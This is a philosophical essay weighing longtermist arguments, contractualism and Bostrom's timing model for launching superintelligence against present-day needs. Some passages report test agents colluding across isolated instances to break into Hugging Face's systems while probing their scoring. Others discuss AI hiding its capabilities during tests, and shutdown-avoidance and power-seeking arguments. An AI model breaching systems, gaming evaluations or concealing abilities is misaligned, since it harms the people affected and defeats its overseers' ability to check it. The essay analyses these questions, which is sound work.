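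In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If every later century carried a one-in-six risk of extinction, humanity would survive only five more centuries on average, and the same reduction in risk would save 50,000 future lives. The more dangerous someone expects later centuries to be, the fewer future lives they can expect to save by preventing a catastrophe now.

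Thorstad also criticises estimates that neglect how populations change. Many assume that people will fill whatever space is available, although birth rates in rich countries have fallen well below the level that keeps a population steady. Even a spacefaring population might grow slowly. *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, describes settlers who take a thousand years to colonise each planet. In that case, under a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, reducing extinction risk is the better choice only if that risk stays below about 0.145 per cent per century.

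These corrections weaken the longtermist case, but they don't reverse it on their own. Even 50,000 future lives are more than the 8,000 present ones. Longtermists can also reply that the danger may be temporary, because humans might learn to control their technology or spread across enough planets that no single disaster could kill them all. If there is one chance in a thousand that this will happen and 10^15 people will follow, it adds a trillion lives to the expected total. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply to his paper, mentions an estimate of 10^52 future people. With that many, almost any chance above zero is enough to outweigh the present lives, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on a future that even its supporters may think very unlikely.

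### Fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty with a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it always lets a big enough prize make up for a tiny chance of winning it. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

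They are reluctant to give up expected value, though, because the alternatives also have strange results. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a long series of gambles. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a million instead. Most people would take the gamble. Each later offer lowers the chance very slightly and multiplies the number of people you could save by a thousand. If you accept every offer, you end up with a minute chance of saving an enormous number. To avoid that, you have to refuse a very slightly lower chance at some point, however many more people you could save. This also seems unreasonable, but many people would rather accept it than let the thousand die.

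Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the relevant chances are absurdly small. They say that cycling 35 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and people wear helmets to guard against it. They estimate that a government that spends $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting disaster. At the same rate, a $10,000 donation has a one-in-ten-billion chance, and they concede that this may be too small to act on.

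The comparison with cycling is a good defence of taking small risks seriously, but it leaves out what people give up to reduce them. A helmet costs little. A government that chose AI safety over nets would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting anything for its money, and 250,000 people whom the nets could have saved would die. Its defenders would have to tell the bereaved families that the gamble was right because the possible benefit was so large. The charge of fanaticism is much weaker when the chance of success is one in a hundred or the safety measure is cheap.

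### Whether a future that never happens is a loss

The right-hand column of the table matters only if it is bad for people never to be born. Suppose a superintelligence releases a virus that kills everyone in a week. Almost every philosopher who has written about extinction would call this terrible, because of the suffering and the deaths. Some think nothing else about it is bad, because the empty planet afterwards is bad for nobody. The victims might still suffer more than in other disasters, since they would lack the usual comfort of knowing that the world will go on.

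In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time. Most people would expect the greater difference to be between peace and the first war.

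A few philosophers think a world without humans would be better than the present one. David Benatar, for example, argues that coming into existence always harms a person. He thinks humanity should die out by having no more children, not by killing people.

These views lead to different conclusions if the superintelligence uses good arguments instead of a virus. Suppose it persuades everyone, without pressure or deception, not to have children, and the last human dies peacefully 120 years later. Anyone who objects only to the killing would have no complaint. Parfit's followers would still think something immense had been lost, and Benatar would welcome the outcome. But people who worry about AI today mostly fear the virus, which would be a horror on all three views.

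Psychologists have tested how widely people share Parfit's judgement. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked extinction as the worst outcome. But in one of the studies, only about 23 per cent thought going from 80 per cent dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead.

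The proportion roughly doubled, to about 47 per cent, when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, and it was 44 per cent when the species at risk was zebras. It rose to about 77 per cent among participants told that humanity would otherwise have a very long future, better than the present in every conceivable way. People seem to focus on the victims when there are any, and to care about the lost future when they are told it would be good.

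Longtermists can cite these results as evidence that people value the future once they notice it, but critics can answer that the researchers promised a wonderful future, and whether humanity has one is disputed. Counting answers can't settle the moral question, but the results suggest that a government that sacrificed living people for the distant future couldn't assume the public agreed.

### Claims that don't add up

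T. M. Scanlon, a contractualist, offers a different reason to reject the longtermist sum. He thinks an act is wrong if any set of principles that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. People have to object on their own behalf, and they can't pool their objections.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by cutting off the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. If the viewers' pleasures can be added together, a large enough audience would justify leaving Jones where he is. Scanlon thinks the staff should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has an objection anywhere near as strong as his.

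Numbers can still matter on this view. Scanlon would send a lifeboat to five swimmers rather than one, because all six have equally strong claims and the extra claims break the tie. Other philosophers would also add up claims somewhat weaker than the strongest one, but not trivial ones. A thousand people who would each lose a leg might then outweigh one who would die, though no number of football fans could outweigh Jones.

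Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to extinction in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). Like Frick, she thinks people who never exist have no claims, so preventing billions of possible births doesn't make it wrong to let humanity end. She also doubts that losing civilisation or rational life would make it wrong. Living people can object to being killed, or to the fear and despair of seeing their world end. On this view, a company that caused extinction by building an AI it couldn't control would wrong everyone it killed, but not the people who would never be born.

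Some future people will exist whether or not we prevent a particular catastrophe, and an AI tyranny could make their lives miserable. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Emma Curran argues that even their complaints are weak. A girl in a malarial area has a real chance of dying if her family has no bed net. If we spend money on nets instead of on preventing an AI catastrophe, each person living a thousand years from now loses only a minute chance of a better life, because the AI spending would probably have made no difference to her. The girl has the stronger claim unless we can add together the tiny losses of many different people.

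Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would excuse too much. A British man who joined the army in the Second World War barely changed any other individual's prospects, yet many people think he ought to have fought. The obvious explanation is that small benefits to millions of people add up. They acknowledge in a footnote that the soldier may differ from a donor who chooses AI safety over nets, because he wasn't passing up a chance to save many identified people.

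They also argue that people who reject utilitarianism should still give great weight to the future. They think people ought to choose an option that is close to the best when the stakes are very high, the option violates no serious right and the personal sacrifice is fairly small. They apply this to charitable giving and careers, but say it doesn't justify atrocities for the sake of the long term. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the idea that high stakes turn the best option into a duty. He also appeals to the non-identity problem. A policy that changes the far future usually changes which people are born, so the people who live in the better future aren't better off because of the policy, since they wouldn't have existed without it.

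Greaves and MacAskill answer that climate policy also changes who is born, and that governments clearly ought to reduce emissions for the sake of later generations. This is a strong reply to the view that we owe future people nothing, but a weaker one to the view that we owe them some protection yet needn't let a child die of malaria to provide it.

Contractualism can also support strict controls on AI, even though it leaves out everyone who might never be born. If a company's product gives everyone a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying, each of the 8 billion people alive has a serious objection of her own, which doesn't need to be added to anyone else's. The size of the risk matters on this view too. A one-in-a-million chance of dying is about the risk of cycling 35 miles, so her objection to it would be much weaker, although unlike a cyclist she didn't choose the risk.

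### How speculative the danger is

Many critics think this debate has already taken up too much attention. They say talk of extinction distracts governments from harms that AI is causing now or will cause soon, such as misinformation and job losses. This can happen because money and political time are limited. A minister with room for one AI bill may have to choose between protecting workers from unfair automated dismissal and regulating the most powerful models.

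But if AI killed everyone in 2040, most of the dead would be people alive today, including the workers the minister wanted to protect. The complaint often overlooks this by treating extinction as a problem for distant generations. A person can reject longtermism completely and still want to prevent extinction. There is also some evidence that concern for one problem doesn't reduce concern for the other. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), participants who were shown news headlines about catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiment measured attitudes rather than spending, so it couldn't show that governments and charities avoid a trade-off between the two.

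Much of the dispute is about what will happen, not whose lives matter. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. They paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the points on which each pair fundamentally disagreed. About two-thirds of these points were claims about causes or forecasts, and only 11 per cent were about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to develop gradually enough for people to build countermeasures, whereas Yampolskiy thinks one failure could be final.

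The guests on one podcast aren't typical of the public, and many are technical experts who prefer to argue about technology. They also left many of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two people who agree that extinction is unacceptable may still disagree about how many malaria nets to give up to reduce the risk.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly favor either side. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that AI systems couldn't yet escape human control in the way experts fear, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously. Experts still disagreed about how likely such an escape was.

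In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

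This is good evidence that agents can cooperate to break rules that block a goal, and that their developers may lack effective barriers to stop them. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take over the world. The agents seem to have been seeking information about a test, and METR found nothing to suggest that they sought lasting power over people.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who predict an AI takeover often miss the difference between having a use for power and being willing to harm people to get it. Their argument starts from the fact that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad replies that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems will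 want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they will permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad examines a mathematical argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) that seems to support the prediction. In their model, an agent that shuts down stays in one state for ever, whereas an agent that keeps running can still reach many. If you shuffle the values an agent assigns to these states in every possible way, staying switched on is the better choice in most cases. Thorstad objects that shuffling an agent's values is little evidence of what it will actually want. He values helping an old woman across the road and abhors robbing her. Swapping those two values would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one.

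He also imagines giving the agent access to "Dreamland", a network of harmless states where it can count sheep but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffled values favour going there. It would then be easy to make dangerous agents harmless. If a clever agent would recognise the trick and avoid Dreamland, then counting the options open to it doesn't reliably predict its behaviour.

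These are good objections to the theorem, but Thorstad's case for optimism about real systems is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot that can describe the right thing to do may not do it when pursuing a goal on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were later-generation systems, and many of them might have answered his question just as well.

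Thorstad concludes that doubts about the danger make it more attractive to spend money on poverty, global health and climate change. That follows if the doubts justify a very low probability of catastrophe, but he has shown only that some leading arguments for a high probability fail. A warning can be right even if it is badly argued, and a government has to decide what to do before anyone knows.

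What a government can fairly ask of people depends on how much it expects to achieve. If its best estimate is that a year of extra safety testing will cut the risk of everyone's death by one in a hundred, it can justify the cost to a taxpayer by pointing to her own life and her children's. If the estimated reduction is only one in a hundred million, the testing saves 80 living people in expectation, and a government that closes her clinic to fund it has to tell her that she is giving up her treatment mainly for people who may never exist. The delay could also deprive her of a cure that advanced AI might have found in time, a kind of loss to living people that Bostrom's 2026 timing model includes.

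## Whether people alive now should accept the risk of superintelligence

A year of extra safety testing might save people alive today from an AI catastrophe. But about 62 million people die each year, and a superintelligence might have cured many of them. Someone who counts only people alive today therefore has reasons both to hurry and to wait.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh these reasons against each other. He considers only the interests of existing people, although his earlier work helped to found longtermism. He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison some critics of AI companies make. A man with severe coronary disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will probably kill him within months, and a successful operation would give him years of better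 health. In reply to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

### Forty years or 1,400

His simplest model is a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one.

1. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.
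2. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07 per cent of people that age die each year, and at that rate a person would live another 1,400 years on average.
3. If the launch goes badly, which has probability x, everyone dies at once.
4. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.
5. This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

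The general condition is x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the corresponding levels of quality of life. If superintelligence increased people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, and life was no better, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If life was also twice as good, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

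The 97 per cent therefore depends on a very large gain in lifespan and on everyone getting it. If only one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years. Launching would raise the average as long as the risk was below 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years. Readers of the paper also objected that death may not be the worst outcome. A few people who controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else alive in servitude, and the formula does not account for lives that are worse than death.

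### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers made AI safer. Bostrom assumes that research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while one person in 40 dies each year of other causes. The best time to launch is when waiting any longer would cost more expected life through ordinary deaths than it would save through safety research. If p₀ is the risk today and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, the best delay in years is

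t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. The formula gives these delays.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
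| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

When research is fast, nobody needs to wait long, and when it is very slow, waiting achieves little unless the risk is enormous.

If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best delay is about nine years. The risk at launch is then still 32 per cent, and life expectancy is 774 years. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to about 4 per cent, but 71 per cent of the people alive today would die in the meantime, and life expectancy would be only about 414 years.

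Bostrom then calculates that if people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay in this case rises from nine years to about 15, because the distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the delay falls to about six years, because impatient people want the better life sooner. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Allowing for this caution, at the level found in studies of health choices, brings the delay back up to about nine years.

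The constant death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At one in 40 a year, nearly 200 million people would die in the first year, three times as many as at the real rate of 170,000 a day. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a ten-year wait, so a more realistic model would favour longer delays.

Better medicine would also favour longer delays. Bostrom says that if doctors were about to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent without superintelligence, waiting 50 years might do existing people no more harm than waiting less than ten years does now. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it is the obvious alternative to taking the risk. He replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far, but agreed that faster progress would be a reason to wait.

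### Moving fast and pausing late

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they are able to deploy a superintelligence, and then pause before they do. Safety researchers can study only weaker systems until then, but once they have the superintelligence, they can test it and use it to help with their work. He expects safety research to progress very rapidly for a few weeks or months, fast for about another year and more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios the best pause therefore lasts between a few months and a few years. Speeding up the earlier work can even make sense, because researchers would reach this productive period sooner.

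The length of the pause can depend on test results. In one version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time they cut its risk by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent risk of causing catastrophe fails a test 30 per cent of the time. The developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

This works only if a dangerous system can't fool its testers. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that a capable AI may notice a test and hide what it can do. He adds that testers have to run a system before they know whether running it is safe. The attack on Hugging Face, which took place during a test, supports this point.

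Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It could push research into secret military projects or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. Computers could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden and more dangerous jump once the pause ended. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading company uses some of its lead to work on safety, since this ends when a rival catches up, but he notes that any lead today is only a few months. A late pause by a government would run most of the same risks as an early one, so these dangers are better reasons to plan a pause carefully than to delay it.

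### The old and the young

The average of 40 years left to live covers people whose interests conflict. If the risk is again 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the formula implies that a woman who can expect to live five more years does best if the launch happens today, while a child who can expect to live 70 more does best if it happens in 17 years. The woman has only about a 3 per cent chance of living another 17 years.

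Bostrom considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off, an approach known as prioritarianism. He thinks this would usually justify an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

Someone could object that the young should have priority because they have had less life. He answers with a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who have the same disease. Both will die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it. That seems right, but both of them would have had 30 years of life if untreated. After a failed launch, a 10-year-old would have had only ten years and an 80-year-old would have had eighty, so the example doesn't show that their complaints would be equal.

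He also rejects the idea that life is complete at about seventy and that later years add little. People may believe this only because old age now tends to bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it also suggests that many would be reluctant to risk the time they have for something better.

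### Children and the survival of humanity

A grandmother might want to delay superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake, even if she would die before the launch. Bostrom accepts this, but points out that young people love their parents and grandparents too, and thinks the two concerns may roughly cancel out. They might not be equally strong, since many old people would give up their own chance of a cure to protect a grandchild, but few grandchildren would risk the whole family's lives to cure one member.

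Many people also want humanity to continue after they die. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that the analysis leaves out his concern for future generations. One reader reprogrammed the model to include a fairly small concern of this kind, with people giving up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, they should then wait about 22 years instead of nine, which halves the risk they should accept at launch from 32 per cent to 16.

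In the online discussion, Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. The critic is right about this, and the surveys in which most people ranked extinction as the worst outcome support him.

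The dispute is partly about how to read the paper. Bostrom sets future generations aside for later work and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He added in the discussion that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that it could be highly misleading to say the model shows that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He thinks philosophers often learn something by working out what follows from one moral theory at a time.

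Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means suggesting a bold conclusion but retreating to a modest one when someone objects. The charge is unfair given the paper's many caveats, but the conclusion does present surgery as the appropriate analogy without any condition. A company director who read only the conclusion could easily take it as advice to go ahead.

### People and their life-years

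Bostrom notes that the risk in his models can also stand for the share of the population that a launch kills. One reader used this to construct a different offer, in which a superintelligence kills 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and gives everyone else 1,400 more years. Each person would have an expected 42 years, two more than the average person has left now, so the offer is an improvement by the standard of the simple model, but hardly anyone would accept it.

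The reader argued that the original gamble is even worse, because the lottery would leave 240 million survivors who could have children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people at random differently from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

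These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they come from outside the model. A Kantian would say that the lottery uses those it kills merely as means to other people's long lives. In the original gamble nobody is sacrificed for anyone else, because everyone lives or dies together. This difference doesn't affect the model's result, because the model counts only expected years. In that respect it resembles utilitarianism, which Regan said treats people as cups that hold something valuable. Life expectancy still matters, and a doctor who ignored it would be failing her patients, but an increase in it isn't enough to justify a launch.

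### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists require an act to be justifiable to each person separately, which is difficult when nobody knows whom the act will harm. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposes an answer called ex ante contractualism. On this view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives them a thousandth of the complaint that certain death would.

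In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) explains the view with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. A second would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about a thousand would probably die. Contractualists who look at the eventual outcome should choose the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one who loses the use of a leg. Frick would choose the second because it is the better bet for every child. A doctor could then tell all the parents, including the bereaved, that she had done what was best for their child given what she knew.

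A similar argument could apply to superintelligence if the 1,400-year figure is right. Even a child with 80 years left would gain expected years from a launch, compared with never having one, if the risk was below 94 per cent. But people can also wait, and no launch date is best for everyone. When people's interests conflict, ex ante contractualism gives priority to the person with the strongest individual complaint. In the earlier example, the woman with five years left would lose about 660 expected years if the launch were delayed by 17 years, while the child would lose about 180 if it happened today. If these were the only two dates available and expected years measured the strength of a complaint, the view would imply launching today, with a 50 per cent chance of killing them both. A contractualist could avoid this by saying that the child's complaint about being killed is stronger than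 the woman's about not being saved, but then expected years alone would no longer determine whose complaint is stronger.

Rüger objects that this approach brings back the adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Zeta's box is ordinary glass, and a shot at it would kill her. The other 25 boxes are heavy glass, and shots at them would leave the hostages slightly but permanently disfigured. You have to choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta's box or at the other 25. A contractualist would save Zeta, since none of the others has nearly as much to lose.

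Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being there. If full health is worth 10, disfigurement 9.5 and death 0, each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualism therefore implies that you should let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger thinks that being unable to see her shouldn't matter. She would still die only because so many others would each be spared a much smaller harm.

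The lottery that kills 97 per cent of people has the same structure. If everyone had 40 years left, it would improve everyone's prospects before the draw, so ex ante contractualism seems to permit it. Frick accepts that his view sometimes needs other principles, such as concern for overall well-being. But that concern wouldn't rule out the lottery, because the lottery also increases the total number of years people can expect to live.

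*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that if contractualists looked only at actual outcomes, they would find it difficult to justify the risks in most public policy. Almost any large road scheme, for example, will eventually involve a death. But if they look only at expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from a calculation of total costs and benefits.

People often accept the risks of roads and factories partly because victims can get compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why those victims should get any. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

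### Who may accept the risk

The analogy between surgery and launching a superintelligence is weakest on consent. A surgeon wrongs a competent patient by operating after the patient has refused, even if the operation adds ten years to his life. A patient who agrees to an operation risks only his own life, but people who agreed to launch a superintelligence would also risk the lives of everyone who had said no. A hospital may let a dying woman try an experimental drug, but not if the drug might kill everyone else on the ward.

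One reader objected that the analysis ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision but still benefit when someone works out the odds for them, and that who ought to decide is a separate question. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means the calculation can't show that a company may launch superintelligence without asking the people it would put at risk.

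Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump across an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Centuries of healthy life are a far better reason to take a risk than five minutes, so the example doesn't show how much risk would be too much. But unlike the AI companies, the driver asks his passengers for their consent. Häggström finds it shocking that the paper on timing doesn't mention consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, although he offers no survey evidence.

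Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that people risk killing others whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu, so imposing such a risk can't be wrong in itself. That is true, but the risk from a single drive is tiny, most people benefit from a system that lets everyone drive, and they can vote to change its rules. A company that took a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone couldn't defend itself in any of these ways.

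Even small risks add up if companies keep taking them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, which would stop almost every large project. Instead he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population, and for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This would be much fairer than leaving the decision to a few executives. But a majority can't consent on behalf of the people it outvotes, just as a village can't vote to take one man's kidney, however many of his neighbours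 need it.

Voters who chose to wait would also be imposing that choice on others. A woman with motor neurone disease who wanted to take the gamble might die before the next vote, and she could reasonably say that nobody asked her whether she was willing to wait. But the disease would kill her, and the voters would only have refused to risk other people's lives to save hers. If they voted for a launch and it went wrong, they would have helped to kill people who had asked them not to.
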